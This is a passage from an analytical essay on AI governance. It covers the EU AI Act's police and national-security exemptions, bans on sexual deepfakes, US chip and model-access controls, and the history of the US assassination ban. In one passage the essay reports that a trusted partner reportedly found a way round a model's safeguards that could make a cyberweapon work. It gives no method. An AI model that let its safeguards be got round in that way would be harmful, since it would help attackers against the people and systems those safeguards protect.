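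The Commission's 2021 proposal already included exceptions for police, according to Statewatch's *EU*. It also excluded systems made exclusively for military purposes but did not mention national security. Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of the EU, added an exclusion for national security in November 2021, after 18 governments had sent written comments. The Council's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) also let police use live facial recognition for more purposes and removed crime analytics from the list of high-risk uses, which face strict rules but no ban. The same draft extended the ban on social scoring from public authorities to private companies, so governments were willing to tighten rules for others while loosening them for their own police.

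The best evidence about individual countries comes from Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*. They obtained more than 100 documents from closed meetings of EU ambassadors. In November 2022, France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs." Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later supported this position.

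Other countries made narrower requests that matched their own policies. Spain, which already used software to predict crime, called it "an important tool" for police. Greece, where many migrants enter the EU, demanded an explicit exclusion for prisons and border zones. France wanted police to be able to use a visible sign of religion or politics, such as a badge, to search for people who were involved in violent extremism or presented a terrorist risk.

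Henning's *The Member States’ Wish List* published the text the Council brought to the final negotiations in December 2023. The table compares that text with Parliament's demands and the final law.

| Subject | Parliament's demand | Council's text | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition by police | Full ban | Allowed for 19 kinds of crime, with 48 hours to seek approval in an emergency | Allowed for 16 kinds of crime, with 24 hours |
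| Emotion recognition | Near-complete ban | Ban only at work and in education | Ban only at work and in education |
| Inferring race, religion or politics from biometric data | Ban unless the person consents | Ban unless the trait is directly linked to a crime or threat | Ban, with an exception for categorising data in law enforcement |
| Predicting crime | Broad ban | Ban on starting an investigation solely because of a prediction | Ban on predicting a person's crimes solely from profiling |
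| National security | No blanket exclusion | States keep their powers, and military and defence systems are excluded | National security systems are excluded too |

Governments conceded most to Parliament on the conditions that police must meet and least on whether the law would apply to their security services at all. The police exemption covers fewer crimes and allows less time than the Council had asked for, and the ban on predicting crime became broader. The emotion recognition ban, however, is almost word for word what the Council proposed. The national security exclusion ended up wider than in the Council's December text, and a source in Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues that the fight over it "was one of the toughest and we lost it."

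### Legal authority and security needs

Governments have a good legal argument for part of the exclusion. The EU has only the powers its members have given it, and its founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Slovenia cited this provision when it added the exclusion, and a court might have struck down a law that conflicted with it.

The treaty is a weaker reason to exclude private suppliers. The Act leaves out national security systems "regardless of the type of entity" that operates them. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, points to rulings by the EU's highest court in 2020 and 2022 that telecommunications companies must follow EU law even when they keep customer data for national security. If the same reasoning applies to AI, the EU could have regulated private suppliers without regulating the intelligence services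 that buy from them.

Slovenia justified the military exclusion by arguing that international law was a more appropriate framework for AI in war. But international talks on autonomous weapons have not produced a binding rule, so for now the exclusion leaves military AI to the general laws of war. ECNL (2022), a civil liberties group, also complained that the draft left unclear whether it covered systems that companies developed on their own initiative for armies, or military work such as peacekeeping.

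The exemptions also serve real security needs. Live facial recognition could find an abducted child more quickly than officers studying photographs. Asking a judge first may delay the search, which is a fair reason for the emergency procedure. However, the exempt uses are not safer than the forbidden ones. The same system can misidentify a face whether a shop or a police force operates it, and a police error can lead to an arrest. By early 2025, reporters had found at least eight people in the United States who were wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match, though these cases generally involved searches of stored images rather than live video.

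The effect of the national security exclusion depends on who decides what counts as national security. The exclusion applies only to systems used "exclusively" for that purpose, so the Act still covers a system that police also use for ordinary crime. But a government that called a protest a security threat could try to take its surveillance outside the Act, much as some governments have called assassinations targeted killings. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, expects the exemptions to have little practical effect because national constitutions still protect people. But Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel says that oversight usually starts only after a violation, and that the people affected often cannot complain or don't trust that anyone will listen.

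Hungary has already tested the police rules. In 2025 it criminalised taking part in Pride events and used facial recognition against participants. Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* reports that three civil liberties groups urged the Commission to act against Hungary for violating the AI Act. Hungary had not invoked national security at that point. Attending a parade is not on the Act's list of serious crimes, so if the police identified people live, no exception seems to have allowed it.

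People outside the EU have even less protection. Statewatch's *EU’s secretive security AI plans need critical democratic scrutiny, says new report* points out that the Act does not cover people abroad whose visa applications EU countries process with AI. These applicants cannot vote in Europe, and no government in the negotiations represented them.

### The Council of Europe's convention

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. Its members drafted the treaty with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. The treaty commits governments to keeping their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It bans no specific uses and only requires each party to consider whether some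 need a ban.

The treaty also largely exempts national security. Governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law, and it does not cover national defence at all. An early draft had included national security. In 2022 the Czech Republic, which then chaired the Council of the EU, set out an option for removing it "because national security is excluded from the scope of the AI Act," according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament meeting shows facial recognition still at the center*. This argument relied on an exemption in a text that was not yet law, and national governments had themselves added that exemption a year earlier.

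The treaty's rules are different for private companies. Each party must address the risks that companies create, but it can either apply the treaty's obligations to them or choose "other appropriate measures". Journalists who followed the talks reported that the United States had pressed for this choice. That would fit American interests, since many of the companies with the most to lose are American. But the negotiations were mostly closed, and there is much less public information about them than about those for the AI Act.

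The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists governments' choices about how to regulate companies under the treaty. Norway will apply the treaty's obligations to companies, while Ukraine will take other measures. The EU will apply the obligations through the AI Act, so joining the treaty requires little of European companies beyond what EU law already requires.

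By late October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel, but not China or Russia. Only the EU had ratified it. The treaty needs five ratifications, three of them from members of the Council of Europe, to enter into force. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards those three. Signing has not yet required governments to do anything.

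### What companies obtained

Company lobbying is harder to trace than government demands, because ministers who want a strong technology industry may favour light rules without being lobbied. A government's statements can at least show when it is using a company's argument. In November 2023, France told other countries' ambassadors that companies might move to "regions where fundamental rights did not play a role" if the EU did not permit wider use of AI. France is home to Mistral AI, one of Europe's leading AI companies. France, Germany and Italy also called for fewer rules on foundation models, the large models behind chatbots.

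Companies gained a provision that lets them judge whether some of their own products are high-risk. A company that decides its product is not high-risk escapes most of the obligations. Parliament's legal service objected that the provision left "a high level of subjectivity" to companies.

The companies did not get everything they wanted in the EU's AI Act. Slovenia's 2021 draft would have exempted general-purpose systems, which can do many different tasks, from all requirements. In a 2022 paper, OpenAI told EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself high-risk, according to documents that Time published the next year, but the paper came too late to explain the exemption in the 2021 draft. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the final Act included rules for general-purpose models.

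Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to serve an industry rather than the public. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about it for a 2024 study. Fifteen described companies influencing which problems policymakers discuss, and 13 described direct advocacy. These counts reflect what the experts had noticed or suspected, not how often companies changed a law. A stronger test would compare drafts from before and after meetings with lobbyists, but those meetings often leave no public record.

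The EU's 2026 amendments delayed the rules for many high-risk AI systems, including those used in policing and border control, from August 2026 to December 2027. Critics saw the delay as giving in to business pressure, according to DW. EU officials blamed delays in writing the technical standards that companies need in order to comply. Both explanations may be true, since late standards made it easier to ask for more time.

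Parliament proposed going further by moving AI in products such as medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules and leaving it mostly to existing product laws. The Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) records that governments did not support such a radical change, and in the end only machinery got special treatment. Parliament had been stricter than governments on police surveillance in 2023, but in 2026 it was more willing than they were to relax rules for manufacturers. Its shift to the right in the 2024 elections may explain part of this difference. The difference also suggests that each institution was more willing to exempt some interests than others.

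### Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material

The same amendments banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. These bans became law unusually fast. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that they were not in the Commission's proposal of November 2025. The Council and Parliament both added them in March 2026, the EU signed the law on 8 July, and the bans apply from 2 December.

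The harm from AI-made child abuse material and fake nudes is much easier to document than the harm from emotion recognition or social scoring. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Around New Year 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, produced sexualised images of real women and children on a large scale. The victims are identifiable, and it is easy to see how a fake nude hurts the person in it. This is close to the kind of harm that Keck and Sikkink expect to produce norms, though they had bodily harm in mind.

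Other countries had already acted, although their laws cover different conduct. In 2024 Australia criminalised sharing sexual deepfakes without consent, and South Korea made it a crime even to possess or watch them. In 2025 the United States criminalised publishing them and required online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. Britain made it a crime to create them or ask someone else to. The EU's ban can also apply to the company that provides the AI.

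That is also where its drafters were most careful about companies' interests. The Council and Parliament agreed to frame the bans narrowly so that they would not cover harmless systems. A company breaks the rule if it sells a system intended to make the forbidden material. A company with a general image generator breaks it only if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. This is a sensible limit, since almost any capable image generator could produce a nude picture. But it also lets the largest companies comply by improving their filters, while makers of "nudification" apps lose their whole business.

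The exemptions from the ban on using AI to create child abuse material are easier to justify than those for national security, because the conduct they allow serves the purpose of the ban. Police can still create such material where national law allows this for an investigation, and testers can try to make a system produce it to check its safeguards.

The speed with which these laws passed supports the harm explanation, but there are two other reasons for that speed. Almost every country already banned child abuse material, so lawmakers were extending an old prohibition to a new tool. They had no comparable ban on emotion recognition to extend. Politicians were also potential victims. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, sued two men over pornographic deepfakes of her. Lawmakers who ban such images are protecting themselves too, as early modern kings did when they condemned assassination.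 But most of the people these laws protect have no political power, and the laws give leaders no special protection.

Hardly anyone with influence wanted to defend these images openly, whereas police forces and interior ministries defended facial recognition. The table compares four of the restrictions. The two that have spread furthest address the best-documented harms, but they also require the least of governments.

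| Restriction | Measured harm | Who bears the cost of compliance | Who is exempt | How far the rule has spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition by police | A few wrongful arrests from related technology; no reliable total | Police forces and their suppliers | Security services, and police for listed purposes | EU, with bans on police facial recognition in some American cities |
| Emotion recognition at work and in education | No reliable count | Employers, schools and software companies | Police, border authorities, and medical and safety uses | Mainly the EU |
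| Sexual deepfakes of real people | Many identified victims, mostly women; no complete count | Users and platforms, and in the EU also AI companies | In the EU, providers of general systems with adequate safeguards | EU, United States, Britain, Australia, South Korea and others |
| AI-made child abuse material | 3,440 videos found by one charity in 2025 | Users and platforms, and in the EU also AI companies | Investigators and safety testers, where national law allows | Extends bans that exist almost everywhere; fewer countries ban the AI tools themselves |

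## Rules on who may have the most capable AI

Most of the bans in Europe's AI Act are use restrictions, which limit what people may do with a technology. Possession restrictions limit who may have it. They can apply to everyone equally, as the 1993 treaty on chemical weapons does, or let some states keep what they deny to others. By December 2026 the main possession restrictions on AI came from the US government and American companies, and most of them were unequal. The obvious precedent for unequal restrictions is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

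### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their nuclear material. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Inspectors can report a member that diverts uranium to a bomb, but the treaty sets no deadline for disarmament, and all five nuclear states still have their weapons.

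India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, mainly because the treaty divides states into those allowed nuclear weapons and those not. After India's nuclear tests in 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, defended them in an article called "Against Nuclear Apartheid". The complaint has force because the exemption reflects which states had the bomb first, and a French warhead is no less destructive than an Indian one.

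The Baruch Plan of 1946, an earlier American proposal, failed partly because it looked even more one-sided than the 1968 treaty. States would have handed all dangerous nuclear work to an international body, but the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They argue that the 1968 treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop anyone else from getting the bomb. This is how such a rule would arise if the interest explanation is right.

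### Did it slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

The difference between nine and 25 doesn't measure the treaty's effect, since Kennedy's warning may have been wrong. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon nuclear programmes, and many states that signed had never wanted a bomb. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this last problem statistically in a 2016 study, and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Iraq, Libya and North Korea all ran secret programmes as members, so the treaty didn't stop determined governments. It probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, with much help from American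 pressure and protection.

Most governments have preferred fewer nuclear states, and each new arsenal adds people and machines that can make a mistake. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that more nuclear states might instead make war rarer, because each would deter attack. If those governments are right, a rule that two superpowers made for selfish reasons has reduced the danger for everyone, including people in states it treats as second-class. Whether an AI restriction prevents harm is therefore a separate question from whose interests it serves.

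### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A country without nuclear weapons can have an economy as good as one with them. The same is much less likely to be true of AI, which has uses in nearly every industry, so a country would lose more by being excluded. Nobody can offer it a separate peaceful version as compensation, because the model that finds a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for a bank. "Chips for Peace", a proposal by O'Keefe that Hatz describes, would have a group of states regulate their own AI developers, share the benefits widely, and withhold essential inputs from states that stay out.

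AI is also harder to detect than nuclear weapons development. Enriching uranium takes a large plant, while a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that a thief can copy. Even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, failed to keep Soviet spies out. Toby Ord concludes from this that rival AI teams would stay close behind a leader whose security was as good as the project's. Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is.

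The dividing line for AI also moves, whereas the nuclear treaty fixed its line at 1967. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* defines frontier models as those that match or exceed today's most advanced ones, so a model can leave the category when better ones appear, while keeping any dangerous abilities it had. A government must then either restrict a growing number of ordinary systems or accept that it has only delayed access to those abilities.

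### Chips

Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so these chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium. In 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to sell certain advanced chips to China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes the aims of American policy since 2018 as keeping the lead in chips and AI and slowing China. These aims serve national interests, but they don't exclude a safety motive, because a country with a comfortable lead can test its systems for longer.

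The relaxation of the controls is harder to explain as a safety measure. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). That payment would not reduce any danger the chip posed in China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales and began to judge them case by case. Buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible, said in a release from the Bureau of Industry and Security that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

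But there is a security argument for selling chips to China. Chinese companies that can buy American chips have less reason to develop their own, and the United States could cut them off later. The Chinese government seems to have seen this risk, since David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Nvidia would also benefit greatly if the world's AI ran on American technology, as its chief executive told the Senate it should (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He said America should get the best chips first and more of them than anyone else.

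At the same hearing, on 3 December 2026, Huang admitted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China. Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips in other countries (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, wanted the door "slammed shut". Its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of "boosting the profits of his company by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Powerful American interests therefore conflict here, so one cannot predict the rule from "the interests of the United States".

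### Access before release

Until 2026 these controls applied to chips and not to the models trained on them. On 2 June, Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework that would give the government early access to new models. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the text. It works as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and other cyber tasks.
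2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough for the framework to cover.
3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The order disclaims any mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licence anyway without authority from Congress.

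Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to much the same effect, ordering Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably identify foreign users, so it switched both models off for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

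Sacks said a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, and so had little commercial reason to exaggerate. Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the demonstration found a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

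The government reportedly had no plans to control comparable models, which suggests it was treating Anthropic differently. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had fought the company over its limits on military use, publicly celebrated the order. Restricting foreigners but not Americans was also odd for a safety measure, since an American criminal could misuse the model as easily as a foreign one. But export law deals with foreigners, and it may have been the fastest tool available.

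Later events make it less likely that the government was acting purely on a vendetta. It lifted the controls within three weeks (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*). Meanwhile, it asked OpenAI, with which it had better relations, to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. OpenAI complied on 26 June and reportedly got approval for a wide release on 8 July, but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

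The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result licensing in practice and warns that a president could secretly favour one company or political party. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same view of the June order from the political right. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) observed that by October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether companies could share them with other governments.

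These measures work best on models that companies keep on their own servers. Open-weight developers lose control of their models once they publish the weights for anyone to run, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Thorlin (2026) adds in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that court rulings have left the American government only a narrow path to regulating such models. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so restrictions on American models may send foreign customers to Chinese developers. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) also raises this danger.

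### Training on a rival's outputs

A developer can catch up cheaply by asking a stronger model many questions and training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. American companies' terms of service forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used its outputs this way, and Anthropic later made similar accusations against Chinese developers. The June 2026 order included a promise to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but did not mention distillation.

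The companies have a reasonable safety argument. A distilled copy may acquire the original's dangerous skills without its safeguards, and the copy's owner may then publish the weights. Distillation also weakens chip controls by reducing the computing power a rival needs.

But the terms forbid competition, not just unsafe copying. They apply even to a careful rival whose copy has better safeguards than the original. Leading companies also trained their own models on vast amounts of text whose authors had never agreed to it. It is difficult to see why learning from a chatbot's answers should need more permission than learning from someone's book, unless the answers are more dangerous, and most are not.

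### Keeping cryptographic weaknesses secret

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), they told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods, and began adding safeguards so that their models would not help anyone develop attacks that exploit such weaknesses. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that newer "post-quantum" standards did not share the weaknesses.

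Shafi Goldwasser, who won a Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, had addressed such secrecy the day before in an article, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing an attack while defenders need time to respond. But she opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The companies cited her article in support of continuing their work. It gives less support to lasting secrecy, since she attributes the strength of modern cryptography largely to open inquiry and independent review. Goldwasser also has a commercial interest, since she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

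The safety case for withholding these methods is strong. People in every country can switch to the new standards without knowing how the attack works, and publishing it now would help criminals first. The companies also seem to have chosen what to withhold based on how dangerous it was. Five days earlier, Anthropic had published separate work on an attack that would need an astronomically large quantum computer, but it withheld weaknesses in systems that people use today. A company that only wanted to keep its methods from competitors would have had reason to withhold both.

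Secrecy still gives the American government an advantage. Its intelligence agencies could use a weakness to read other countries' messages until those countries change their systems. There is no public evidence that the agencies have done so, but a foreign government has no way to check.

### A proposed ban and an alleged cartel

Restrictions on who may have the most capable AI do not necessarily protect those in the lead. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, almost a year after a public statement called for a similar ban. According to a November report in Reason magazine, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar later gave priority to a narrower ban on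 AI that builds better AI.

The bill reverses the nuclear bargain by requiring the leading country to give up the technology first. The leading American companies would lose most, so the interest explanation predicts strong opposition, and the bill has not become law. Critics can also argue on safety grounds that if China did not accept a similar ban, American restraint might only change who built superintelligence first. Supporters could answer that the United States could more credibly ask China to stop if it had already banned superintelligence at home.

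Companies could instead agree among themselves to slow down, but such an agreement may be illegal. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an unlawful agreement between competitors. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

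The subscribers will have to prove that the companies agreed to slow down, because saying in public that everyone should do so is not an agreement. If they prove it, good intentions may not help the companies much. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, although the association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Courts applying antitrust law have good reason to be suspicious of safety pacts, which can look identical to cartels to a customer, who gets less, and gets it later, in both cases.

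### Who gains and who loses

The table shows the likely effects of each restriction.

| Restriction | Leading US companies | Open-weight developers | China | States without frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | AI developers keep a lead; Nvidia loses sales | Chinese ones lose computing power | Loses, but has more reason to make its own chips | Buyers may face suspicion of resale |
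| Government access before release | Lose time and control, unless officials favour them | May gain customers | Gains if foreign customers switch | Wait for access and have no say |
| No training on outputs | Gain protection from cheap copies | Lose a quick way to catch up | Loses the same | Lose some cheaper models |
| Secrecy about cryptographic weaknesses | Gain influence with government | Cannot study the methods | Cannot easily copy the attack | Gain time, but depend on American advice |
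| US ban on superintelligence | Lose their most ambitious projects | American ones lose too | Gains, unless it accepts the same ban | Gain safety if China follows |
| Slowdown agreed by companies | Gain relief from competition | Gain time to catch up | Gains time to catch up | Get new systems later |

States without frontier models have the least influence on these rules. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, belonged to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while a hundred other states belonged to none. The effect was clear under the Anthropic order, when allies lost access overnight along with rivals.

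### Is it safer if fewer developers have it?

Suppose each developer of very capable AI has a 1 percent chance per year of causing a disaster, and that these chances are independent. With three developers, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 3 percent. With thirty, it is about 26 percent. Each of the three would have to be almost ten times as dangerous before spreading the technology to thirty became the safer choice. A regulator can also watch three companies more closely than thirty, and can order them to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, which is impossible once the weights are public. Restricting access also gives the people who defend banks and hospitals time to repair their systems before attackers get the same tools.

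Fewer competitors might also mean less pressure to rush. Stafford and colleagues, whose model Hatz summarises, found that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. However, that finding is a reason to prefer a clear leader, so a rule that leaves two rivals almost level could be worse than a rule that lets a third fall behind, or than no rule.

The first argument against concentration is that the calculation counts developers only as sources of accidents, although they also find one another's mistakes and build defences. If three companies share a flaw, outsiders may be unable to find it. Huang argues that open models let researchers examine AI and improve its safety, and his interest in selling them chips does not make this false.

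A small group with sole access to the most capable AI could deliberately misuse it to watch citizens, rig a market or keep itself in power. Limiting the number of developers does not reduce that danger and probably increases it, because victims and rivals would have no comparable tools. Exclusion can also provoke the competition it was meant to prevent, as it did when the Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan and built its own bomb.

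The disagreement is therefore largely about which danger is worse. Concentration helps most against a disaster that any one careless or malicious user could cause, such as an engineered pandemic, and least against abuse by the people in charge. The nuclear treaty avoided some of the risk of abuse because a government can hardly use nuclear weapons to monitor its own citizens. A safety case for concentrating AI also needs limits on the holders, such as courts that can review their decisions and outside experts who can test their models.

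### Telling a safety motive from a commercial one

A company may ask for the same rule whether it fears a disaster or its competitors. One way to tell these motives apart is to check whether the rule would exempt an equally safe rival. By this test, the ban on training on outputs suggests a concern about competitors. Secrecy about cryptography fits a safety motive better, because it depends on how dangerous a finding is.

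Whether a company keeps supporting restrictions that hurt it is also evidence of its motives. Days before the June order, Amodei had called for a government power to block models that outside assessment found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. When the government withdrew Anthropic's own models, the company objected to the evidence and the process but still supported such a power. That is some sign of sincerity, though not conclusive, since a large company might expect to pass tests that smaller rivals could not afford.

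A company's caution before selling shares is similarly ambiguous. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI limited the strongest cyber abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, while it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. A wide release would probably have earned more immediately, but telling investors that a product is too powerful to release also advertises it.

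Internal documents would be better evidence than public behaviour. They would support the safety explanation if executives discussed a slowdown mainly in terms of test results and accidents, and weaken it if they discussed prices, market share or when a rival's model would be ready. The antitrust suit could reveal such documents if it lasts long enough for the court to order the companies to hand them over.

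The most useful evidence about the government would be its unpublished framework and a record of its decisions. Outsiders could then check whether companies with equally capable models had waited equally long, and whether any company had gained by pleasing the president.

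## How the assassination norm was narrowed and broken

Most restrictions on AI are too new for any government to have weakened them. The norm against assassinating foreign leaders is much older, and declassified documents show how American officials narrowed it case by case. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and openly acknowledged it.

### A ban without a definition

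In 1975 Senator Frank Church's committee reported on American plots against foreign leaders. It found at least eight CIA plots to kill Fidel Castro and examined cases in which the United States had worked through others, such as the killing of the Chilean general René Schneider. The committee called assassination immoral, difficult to carry out and likely to backfire, and asked Congress to outlaw it.

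The committee wanted a broad ban, as Trenta (2021) describes in *Death by Reinterpretation*. It would have covered failed attempts and the use of proxies, and protected leaders of insurgent groups and political parties as well as members of governments. It would have made exceptions only for extreme emergencies, declared wars, and military action under the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law that limits a president's power to fight without Congress.

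President Gerald Ford headed off such a law in February 1976 by issuing an executive order, which a later president can change or revoke alone. The order forbade government employees to take part in "political assassination" but did not define it. Trenta finds that the White House left the term vague deliberately, to avoid constraining later presidents. Jimmy Carter removed the word "political" in 1978. Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12333 of 1981, which still applies, says that nobody working for the government or acting on its behalf "shall engage in, or conspire to engage in, assassination," but it doesn't define the term either. The 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on nuclear weapons also leaves its key term undefined.

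### Reinterpretation under Reagan

William Casey, Reagan's CIA director, believed the 1970s reforms had crippled the agency. Trenta argues that Casey and a few like-minded officials gutted the ban without repealing it, mainly by changing what counted as assassination and where the ban applied.

A CIA manual that became public in 1984 advised Nicaraguan rebels to "neutralize" selected judges, police and security officials. The White House said the government had not broken the ban because a low-level employee had written the manual without approval. Casey told Congress in a secret letter that the advice concerned guerrilla warfare, which he treated as neither peace nor ordinary war. Duane Clarridge, the CIA officer in charge of the operation, told Congress that only the killing of a head of state counted as assassination.

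A similar argument arose over sniper rifles for Afghan fighters, which some officials wanted them to use against Soviet generals. CIA lawyers warned that it would be hard to claim the rifles were for anything but assassination. Casey responded by calling them hunting rifles, since "what they choose to hunt is their decision, not ours." After the bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut, the CIA's chief lawyer advised that the assassination ban did not cover terrorists. In March 1985 a car bomb meant for a Lebanese cleric missed him and killed 80 people. Trenta blames a CIA-trained team, while *Killing Norms Softly* (Banka and Quinn 2018) describes the bombers as prospective contractors who acted without approval.

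In April 1986 American aircraft bombed Libya after a deadly attack on a Berlin nightclub. One target was the compound where the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, lived. Officials had postponed the raid to get fresher information on where he was, and an Air Force officer later said that "the assassination was the big thing." The White House denied this, but it had prepared a statement that would have called his death "a fortuitous by-product" of self-defence. Two years before the raid, officials had argued that the ban on assassination protected only heads of state. The State Department's lawyer, Abraham Sofaer, argued that even a head of state has no immunity while he is at a legitimate military target.

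Scholars disagree about how much force the ban still had by then. Banka and Quinn think it tightly constrained American policy until 2001. Under Bill Clinton, the CIA understood that it should try to capture Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, and could kill him only during a genuine attempt at capture. One senior officer said he would have refused a direct order to kill bin Laden. Trenta attributes Clinton's caution more to the risk of civilian deaths, the fear of criticism and the lack of a good method than to the ban.

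The ban evidently still made a killing harder to authorise, because Clinton's orders were convoluted. Officials who testified after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had a reason to blame the rules, since people wanted to know why bin Laden was still alive, but the orders date from before the attacks. Trenta is more convincing on the ban's legal meaning. In 1989 an army memorandum concluded that killing in self-defence was not assassination, whether the target was a terrorist group or another nation.

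### From assassination to targeted killing

As late as July 2001, the American ambassador to Israel said that the United States was "very clearly on record as against targeted assassinations" of Palestinian militants. Two months later President George W. Bush secretly authorised the CIA to kill members of al-Qaeda, but he left the ban on assassination in place. Robert Grenier, a former head of counterterrorism at the CIA, later acknowledged that the agency would once have called such killings assassination but now considered them self-defence. The new label, "targeted killing", placed them under the laws of war, where killing an enemy is normal.

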